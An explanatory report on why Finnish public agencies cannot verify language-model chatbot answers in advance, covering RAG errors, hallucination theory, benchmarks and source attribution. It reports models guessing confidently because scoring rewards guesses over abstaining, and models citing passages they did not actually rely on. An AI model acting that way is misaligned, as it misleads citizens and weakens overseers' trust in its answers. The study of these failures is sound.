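# Why a language model's answers cannot be verified before deployment, and what checking them afterwards can and cannot catch

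## What would it mean to verify a chatbot's answers before launch?

Public agencies use chatbots, programs that answer questions in conversation, to advise citizens on taxes, permits and benefits. For years these programs could only give answers that staff had written beforehand. Many newer ones use a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a learned probability distribution. The model composes each answer after the question comes in, so nobody at the agency can read that answer before launch.

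Finnish law nevertheless requires such a reading. Since 1 May 2023, section 6a of the Digital Services Act has allowed an authority to give automated advice only if it has verified in advance that the content of the advice is appropriate. Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) sets five more conditions. The exchange must not produce an official decision. The authority must also have verified in advance that the chatbot's language is good. Users must be told that they are exchanging messages with a machine, and they must be able to reach a human official and save the conversation. In addition to the advance checks, the authority must monitor the quality of the advice once the service is running and name a person responsible for the monitoring. Chatbots already in use in May 2023 had 18 months to comply.

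The government's bill for the rule, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Hallitus, 2022), requires an authority to create the content itself, or at least control and supervise it. The check was to happen in advance because it settled which official is liable for an error, namely whoever wrote or approved the text, as with advice on an agency's website. According to the bill, there was no settled way to assign that liability for a chatbot that works without human control, and the bill leaves such systems out.

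Officials have read the words "at least control and supervise" as excluding language models, even supervised ones. According to Antti Helin of the Finance Ministry, in *Automaation lisääminen viranomaisten neuvonnassa*, automated advice must at present consist of answers that the authority has written or checked, passed on unchanged. Helin says the drafters deliberately used this requirement to keep AI out until the legal questions were resolved. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health also concluded that the rule in practice excludes large language models, in *Lomake asiakasorganisaatioille* (2024), its reply to a questionnaire about obstacles to automation.

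### A question that meets a stored answer

A hypothetical agency pays a housing allowance and requires recipients to report a rise in income of more than 200 euros a month. Recipients who also draw a student grant must report any rise at all. A student who gets both benefits finds a weekend job that pays 150 euros a month and asks the agency's chatbot: "I get housing allowance and I've started working weekends. Do I have to tell you?" The answer is yes because of the grant, which the student has not mentioned.

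A pre-written-answer chatbot selects from a finite set of answers that staff wrote and checked in advance. Here an official would have written a text on changes in income some months earlier, giving the 200-euro limit and the exception for students, and a lawyer at the agency would have approved it. The program only has to find this text. Older designs use if-then rules, in which certain keywords in the question lead to a certain reply, as Kristi Nickodem explains for the UNC School of Government in *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*. "Housing allowance" together with "working" might lead to the text on income. Some later designs use machine learning to recognise what the question is about, but the replies are still pre-written. Either way, the student reads the wording that the lawyer approved, including the exception.

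To verify such a chatbot before launch, someone who knows the law reads its whole stock of answers.

Verifying every answer before launch takes a lot of work and produces a chatbot that often has no answer to give. *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), the government's bill to replace the present rule, describes the drawbacks. Staff have to write and check each answer separately, many questions have no stored answer, and the program sometimes fails to recognise a question that does have one. The Finnish Immigration Service introduced a chatbot of this kind, Kamu, in 2018 and closed it in October 2024, saying that it no longer met customers' needs well enough.

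The program can also match a question to the wrong text. If the word "working" leads it to a text on unemployment benefit, the student receives a lawyer-approved text that has nothing to do with housing allowance. Checking the texts in advance does not catch this error, because the program matches a text to the question later, when no official is there to check the match.

### The same question without a stored answer

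In a generative chatbot, a language model writes the answer when the question arrives. The chatbot usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the agency's own documents and gives the model the passages it finds to use in the answer.

Before launch, staff choose the collection, such as the agency's web pages and benefit guides, and software cuts it into passages of a few paragraphs each. When the student's question comes in, a search program scores the passages by how closely they match it and keeps the closest few. Here it might keep a passage on changes in income and another on how to report them.

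Software then joins several pieces into one long text. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions that the agency or its supplier writes once and that the user normally does not see. For example, the instructions might be to answer only from the passages below, to write plainly, and to refer the user to the telephone service if the passages hold no answer. The passages, any earlier messages in the conversation, and the student's question follow. The language model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens. Training has made models likely to follow a system prompt, but no separate program enforces the instructions, which work only by making some continuations more probable than others.

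The model now computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Suppose "Yes" gets 60 percent, "No" 25 percent and "That" 10 percent, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The program draws one token at random in those proportions, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. If the program drew "No", the words after it have to follow from "No". A hundred-word answer takes at least a hundred draws, usually more, and the full answer does not exist until the last one.

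Because of sampling, the same question can get two different answers. An operator can mostly prevent this by switching the randomness off, so that the program always takes the most likely token. The bigger obstacle to advance verification is that inputs vary. If another student writes "got a saturday job, does that matter for my allowance", that is a new input with its own probabilities. Earlier messages also change the input, so the response to the same question may change with the conversation around it, as Nickodem points out for the UNC School of Government. Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, similarly observed in Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausunto* (2026) that once AI composes the answers, getting faultless advice would apparently depend more than it does now on whether the citizen phrases the question well, for instance by using the right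 terms.

Among the Finnish services surveyed for the Hallitus bill of 2026, the busiest handle hundreds of thousands of conversations a year. An agency cannot list in advance everything that so many people will type, so it cannot generate and check all the answers before launch.

A generative chatbot is disqualified more because it writes its answers after launch than because it uses a language model. An agency could presumably have a model draft answers, have officials correct and approve them, and then launch a chatbot that gives only those answers. Section 6a also doesn't cover tools that only staff use, so an official may consult a language model and then answer the citizen in person. In a mixed design, the chatbot gives a stored answer where one fits and composes one where none does, and only the stored answers can pass the advance check.

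### What counts as a correct answer

Section 6a refers to "appropriate" content but does not define the word. The drafters came closest to defining it in their explanation of the condition on good language, which they meant to reduce the risk of advice that is deficient, wrong or open to misreading. A somewhat stricter standard is useful for public advice. Under it, an answer is correct if it is true, leaves out nothing that changes the outcome, and applies to the person's situation.

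The student's question shows that an answer must be complete and applicable as well as true. "Recipients must report a rise in income of more than 200 euros a month" is true of the housing allowance, but it omits an exception that reverses the outcome for this student. A true and complete account of what people on unemployment benefit must report would not apply to the student.

An official can check a general statement against the law before anyone asks a question. But whether an answer applies, and often whether it is complete, depends on who is asking. The student left out the one fact that mattered, as people do when they don't know which facts matter. A good adviser would have asked about other benefits or stated the exception unprompted. The official who wrote the stored text included the exception by thinking ahead about who might read it. Carefully prepared answers can therefore cover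 much of what makes an answer correct, though never all of it, and section 6a requires only that the authority has verified the content.

### Answers, documents or average performance

Agencies that want to use language models have suggested verifying something other than the answers. One agency proposed such a plan in 2024, in another reply to the questionnaire mentioned above, *Lomake asiakasorganisaatioille*. The agency would limit the chatbot to a closed library of material that it had checked was appropriate. It would test the prompt and the resulting answers on a sufficient scale, before launch and during operation, and it could review real customer conversations, picked at random or because of feedback. The agency wrote that this ought to be enough. It described the plan as a change that the law needed, so it evidently did not think that section 6a already permitted it.

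Section 6a concerns the advice that the citizen receives, so each answer would have to be verified. The plan instead calls for verifying the source documents in the closed library and testing how well the system performs on average. People loosely call a chatbot "verified" after any of these checks, but an agency that has done one has not necessarily done the others.

Checking the documents is worth the trouble. Where an agency's website is ambiguous, outdated or contradictory, a RAG chatbot will reproduce those flaws, as the UNC School of Government warns. Hallitus (2026) also credits RAG with a considerable reduction in hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a language model that are false or have no support in the material it was given. (Why models produce them is a subject of its own.)

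But suppose the invented agency has checked every page in its library and every page is right. The 200-euro limit is on the page about changes in income, and the exception for students is on a different page, about combining benefits. The student's message mentions housing allowance and work but not a grant, so the search program picks the page about income and not the one about combining benefits. The model then writes, "No. You only need to report a rise in income of more than 200 euros a month." The limit in this answer comes straight from a verified page, but the student reports nothing, breaks the rule, and may later have to pay money back. The error arose when the search program selected the passages and the model drew a conclusion from them. Both steps happened after the officials had finished checking.

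Measuring average performance does cover those steps, because it examines the final answers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) does this for British government information. Its dataset pairs each question with the answer expected from gov.uk, the UK government's website. The evaluation measures whether a language model's answers to these questions are factual, whether the model declines to answer, and whether it gives more or less information than gov.uk. To judge factuality, the method breaks each answer into single factual claims and verifies those. The results describe the model's performance over the whole set of questions. If a chatbot answered 95 of 100 test questions correctly, the agency would know something useful about the chatbot but still not know whether the reply to the student was right.

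The Finnish government's 2022 bill treated testing and content verification as separate duties. It included a duty to verify content, and a further paragraph would have required authorities to run planned, documented tests before launch, with a named person in charge. The act as passed has no such paragraph. Even under the bill, excellent test results would not have released an agency from verifying the content of its advice.

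## Why do language models give wrong answers?

The chatbot in the housing allowance example answered "No" when it could have said that the answer depends on which other benefits the student receives. It made this error partly because the search program didn't find the page with the exception. But language models also tend to answer confidently when they lack the facts, and much of this tendency comes from how developers train and test them.

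*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts a huge collection of text well. In post-training, the developer turns this base model into one that answers questions, often by rewarding responses that people or other models prefer. The paper argues that errors arise in pretraining even if every sentence in the collection is true, and that they persist after post-training because most tests reward guessing.

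### From judging statements to writing them

Deciding whether a finished statement is valid seems easier than writing a valid one. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will presumably write some false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into an inequality.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now set the base model a quiz in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random picks from E. The model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Then:

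```
err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

- err is the share of false statements in what the base model writes.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the 1/|E| line and the share of real text that those statements make up.

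The proof depends on the probability the model gives each statement. If the model passes a false statement in the quiz, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will also write it at least that often. Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30 percent of real text. If it is well calibrated, about 30 percent of its own output must also consist of statements with a probability of 1/|E| or less. True statements in this group can make up at most |V|/|E| of all the model's output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the group must be false. The factor 2 appears because true and false statements each fill only half the quiz.

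Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to statement x. If the statements above the line had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable factor would lower the loss. δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor, and the slope is zero at a minimum. A model can avoid the errors that the bound implies only if its δ is larger. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly.

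### Birthdays

Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people, none of which appeared in its training text. Ignoring leap days, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so V has 1,000 statements and E has 364,000. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a calibrated model must give each of the 365,000 statements the same probability, 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects every item in the quiz and gets the true half wrong, for an err_iiv of 0.5. With δ at zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

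Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because their training text repeats it many times. How much a base model hallucinates therefore depends on how often it meets a question that its training text never answered. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such a quantity. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern people who appear in it only once, new people were still turning up at about that rate, and the next example has roughly a one-in-five chance of being about somebody new. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this idea to derive a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models. The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and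 to the answer "I don't know":

```
err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" is the smallest such number for any question. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the second term is about 0.5 points and the third about 1.5, so a calibrated base model errs at least 18 percent of the time. With a million examples, the third term grows to 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to about 8 percent. The errors come from birthdays the model never saw. The singletons only serve to estimate how many of those there are, and the model may well remember every birthday it saw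 once.

Benefit rules are partly arbitrary, like birthdays. Nothing about housing allowance implies that the reporting limit is 200 euros and not 150. Many web pages probably repeat a national limit, while a small town's parking fee may appear on only one. By this reasoning, a model that answers without consulting documents should do worse on the parking fee.

The theorem about singletons covers only facts without a pattern. Models also err when a pattern exists but they capture it badly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Errors in the training text cause further wrong answers. The paper doesn't cover mistakes that depend on information missing from the prompt, such as the grant that the student did not mention.

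### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining is certain to earn none.

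Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 700 questions on a 1,000-question test. One abstains on the remaining 300 and scores 700. The other guesses on them, gets 30 right by chance, and scores 730, because its 270 wrong answers don't lower the score.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

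The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain how much hallucination in real models it explains. That depends on how much developers train models to raise such scores or use the scores to choose between models, and the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the work entirely theoretical.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t). This is positive when c is above t, zero when c equals t, and negative when c is below t.

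With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95 percent chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). One with an 80 percent chance loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and the birthday guess loses almost 9. Kalai and colleagues think a general test cannot practically match the penalty to real harm, because the harm differs between uses. An agency has fewer uses to consider, and one that thinks a wrong answer about benefits outweighs nine right ones could set t at 0.9. The scheme requires models that can estimate their own chance of being right, and the paper does not settle whether current models can.

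Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main tests, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence. One prominent ranking, the general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has since moved that way. It now gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on factual questions and 5 percent to a hallucination measure that rewards not guessing, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model knows 60 percent of the answers and would guess a tenth of the others correctly, guessing whenever it doesn't know would add 0.4 points to its index score through accuracy and subtract 5 through the hallucination measure.

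### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They define a function f that gives the correct output for every possible input, and count any departure from f as a hallucination. They list the models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. They then use diagonalisation to construct an f whose answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, whose answer to s₂ differs from h₂'s, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If f's answer to each sₙ instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model on the list hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, a stronger result that *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also recounts.

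The proof is sound, but its f is constructed to contradict the models, whereas the rules on housing allowance were not written that way. The theorem rules out a model that answers everything correctly whatever the truth is. It does not show that a model must get one agency's rules wrong.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, because people may almost never ask those questions. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ever type one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but prove that enough good-quality training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. An agency can't use this result to determine how close today's models are to a negligible hallucination rate.

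The claim that hallucination is inevitable is weakened further by a model's ability to say "I don't know". Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from f as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when f has an answer. But a hallucination is ordinarily defined as a plausible falsehood, and "I don't know" isn't one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is much like a chatbot with pre-written answers, and it would also leave many questions unanswered.

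I find nothing in either theorem that forbids a useful chatbot from hallucinating very seldom.

 

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis's test of the same name, which measures factual knowledge and gives credit for abstaining. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At the launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions because the firm removed those that had become too easy, and the models answer without search or other tools.

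Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The net score runs from −100 to 100; right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and abstentions carry no penalty.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on the other 9 percent. So when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, rather than a partial answer or none. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had a hallucination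 rate of 4 percent. OpenAI's models have improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92 percent for its predecessor.

A hallucination rate of 4 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to 4 percent of the questions it didn't get right, not to 4 percent of all questions. If a model with that rate got 40 of 100 questions right, it would give two or three wrong answers and leave about 58 questions without a full answer. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 percent, among the lowest. An example in OpenAI's summary suggests why a small model can have such a low rate. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

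### Six chatbots on election rules

An agency's chatbot can look things up, so a test with search switched on is closer to how it is used. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten American states. Half of the 2,400 answers were in English and half in Spanish. Of the total, 1,800 were answers to ordinary voters' questions, such as whether one can vote by mail, and 600 were answers to leading questions built on false or misleading claims.

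The researchers used official sources to compile a full reference answer to each ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible faults in the responses, and seven analysts graded the responses by hand. They called a response accurate only if it was current and complete for what the question asked. An incomplete response got the main point right but left out details, so a voter who followed it might miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. An outdated response presented old rules or dates as current, and an inaccurate one contradicted the reference answer or invented a requirement.

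In English, 71 percent of the responses to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percent incomplete, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark worst with 61 percent. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete responses fell to 55 percent, mostly because more responses were incomplete. The chatbots did much better on the leading questions, refuting the claim in 91 percent of the English responses and affirming it in about 1 percent.

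These percentages are not typical error rates for public advice. The researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, asked each question only once, and used the free default models available in June. Developers have since released newer models. Error rates also depend on how errors are counted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the firm Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of election answers from four chatbots. De la Fuente's team graded 12 percent of the English answers as outdated or inaccurate, but the two studies used different questions and criteria.

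### Errors that remain with RAG

Web search makes these chatbots a form of RAG that uses the open web instead of an agency's library. An agency should expect similar mistakes, although it is rarely clear from the finished answer which step failed.

The search may bring back the wrong passage, as it did for the student, or the model may not search at all. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched when its response had no citations, and only about a third of those responses were complete. The wording of the question also matters. Utah's mail ballots ask for four identification digits, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and 4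 of those 9 explained the signature check. A broad question may well lead the search to general pages that omit such details.

A passage can be on the right subject but out of date, or it can conflict with another passage. Arizona normally gives voters five business days after an election to fix a signature problem, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline. The researchers suspect that current information was hard to find, since nearly all the models made the same mistake. A search program that ranks passages by how closely they match the question cannot determine which deadline is in force unless someone has labelled the passages with dates or removed the old one.

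Even with the right document, a model may leave out an exception. Chatbots oversimplified what happens in Ohio when a voter misses the deadline for reporting a new address, and some responses elsewhere failed to mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot. GDP.pdf, a test built by the company Surge AI, gives models the complete documents so that they don't have to search for them. Its 100 tasks require models to combine text, tables, footnotes and exclusions from long professional documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2 percent of the tasks. Each task has almost 13 criteria on average and one omission is enough to fail, so many of the failed answers were mostly right, though a single omission was also enough to mislead the student.

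Finally, a model can mix general knowledge from its training into an answer based on the passages. In June 2026, DeepSeek's model described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses, even though it could search the web. Some of these errors may have come from old web pages and others from old training data. In the housing allowance case, the passages might give the reporting limit but no deadline, and the model might add "within 14 days" because many other benefits have that rule, even if the system prompt tells it to use only the passages. The invented deadline would then appear beside the verified limit, in the same official tone. Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

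## Why can an answer not be traced to its source?

Suppose the housing allowance chatbot gives a recipient an invented deadline of 14 days, and the recipient asks where it came from. A full explanation would identify which training texts led the model to write it, which of the passages supplied with the question it was based on, and what computation inside the model produced it. Tracing works best for the passages, because an operator can remove one and run the question again to see whether the deadline still appears. Testing a training text this way would require retraining the model without it.

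### Which training texts shaped the answer

A language model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that together determine the probability of each next token, rather than a stored collection of the texts it learned from. In training, a program takes a batch of text, calculates which small change to each parameter would make that text more probable, and makes those changes. It then adjusts the same parameters for the next batch. A web page about a 14-day deadline for sickness benefit therefore changes numbers that also affect spelling, French verbs and other deadlines, and millions of later pages change them further.

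The obvious way to measure a page's influence is to leave it out, train the model again and compare the answers. With hundreds of millions of pages, nobody can afford that. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

```
I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
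```

- z is the training text, and z′ is the answer under investigation together with its question.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. The ᵀ turns the list on its side for the multiplication.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the gradient of z into an estimate of how the parameters would move if z were missing.

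In a toy model with a single parameter, if the gradient is −2 for the training text and −3 for the answer, and the curvature is 4, then the score is (−3) × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. A positive score means that the loss on the answer would rise without the training text, so the text made the answer more likely. The rise equals the score divided by the number of training texts, so it is 0.0015 for 1,000 texts.

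For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method drops H and compares only the two gradients. Other methods keep a few blocks of H or rebuild it from much smaller tables, and they usually compress the gradients too. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) cut each gradient down to about 65,000 numbers in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, but their index of 365 million passages still took 87 terabytes.

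The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, where it curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the score measures. Even an exact calculation could mislead, because if a hundred pages mention a 14-day deadline, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they may explain the answer.

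Chang and colleagues tested whether the training passages that most influence a model's answer are the ones that state the fact. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a certain college is located, they ranked every passage in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data by influence. At least one of the top ten passages stated the fact in 51.5 percent of cases. When the passages were ranked with BM25, an old search formula that only compares words, the figure was 84.5 percent.

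Word search (BM25) was better at finding the fact, but the passages it found affected the model less. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on a single passage, passages from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as those from BM25. In a separate test with Wikipedia sentences, the influence method's picks also had more effect than the sentences that stated the fact.

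In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different man, a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The first name may well have led the model to the city. The 14-day deadline could likewise come from pages that never mention housing allowance. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained longer, so the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state it may be narrower in today's much larger models.

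Sindlinger and colleagues later checked influence scores more directly. They removed all the training sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern, trained a second model without them, and confirmed that it had not learned the fact or pattern. They then tested whether the removed sentences had high influence scores for the model trained on all the data. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The models were small, of the GPT-2 type, and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

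Which training texts appear to matter also depends on the method used to score them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, or the similarity of the texts. Methods of different types agreed poorly on which texts mattered, and their level of agreement varied by task. Retraining could settle such a disagreement, but it takes a lot of computation even at research scale. It took about 5,700 hours of GPU time in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

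### Finding the same words in the training data

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for text that matches an answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It does not try to estimate how much that text influenced the answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those with the least common wording. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. Because its index of the training data is sorted in advance, it can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

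This is useful for checking a claim. When the institute's model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found documents with the same words, often with a link to the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as a cause of the answer or evidence for it. "Within 14 days" probably occurs on thousands of pages, and the model might have written it even if any one of those pages had been missing from its training data.

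A missing match proves little either, because rewording the text breaks the match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables made OLMoTrace much worse at finding the origin of longer pieces of code. Matches can also be in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision itself. The decision's share would be small in any case because it takes few words, but it is the part somebody would want to trace.

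An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't use any of these methods, because they require the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Providers tend not to release either.

### Whether the cited document supports the claim

The agency does have the documents that its search program gave the model. It can tell the model to cite them, and a citizen can then open the cited page. But the page may not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the model didn't use it to write the answer.

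Support is easier to measure. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it with a program called SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the program generates medical questions like those on health forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into single statements, and checks every statement against the sources. Wu's team ran it on seven models with 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of the answers contained something the sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of the statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

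Newer models have had the same trouble. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from web searches. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent. The scoring was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it.

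An agency's chatbot, which typically reads a few passages, should do better than a program that writes long reports. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, the pages supported 79 percent of its claims. With up to 150 calls, the figure fell to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 percent.

A source can fully support a claim and still not be enough for the student with the weekend job. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The wrong "No" to the student could have included a citation to the page about changes in income. That page exists and gives the 200-euro limit, but it isn't adequate for someone with a student grant.

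### Whether the model used the document it cites

A model may generate an answer from its training and then cite whichever passage seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

To detect post-rationalization, researchers gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase contains no new information, so a model that cites the passage it relied on should ignore it.

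Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment and added a control by counting how often the model cited the same passage with nothing pasted in. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model always cited passages that it had already cited for another statement, even without the pasted words. A raw figure like the 55 percent may therefore have little to do with those words. The control didn't undermine the result for relevant but uncited passages, because the model had not cited them for the statement in question before the change.

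The rates were much lower than in the original. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Three related models, trained with rewards for finding correct answers, did no better.

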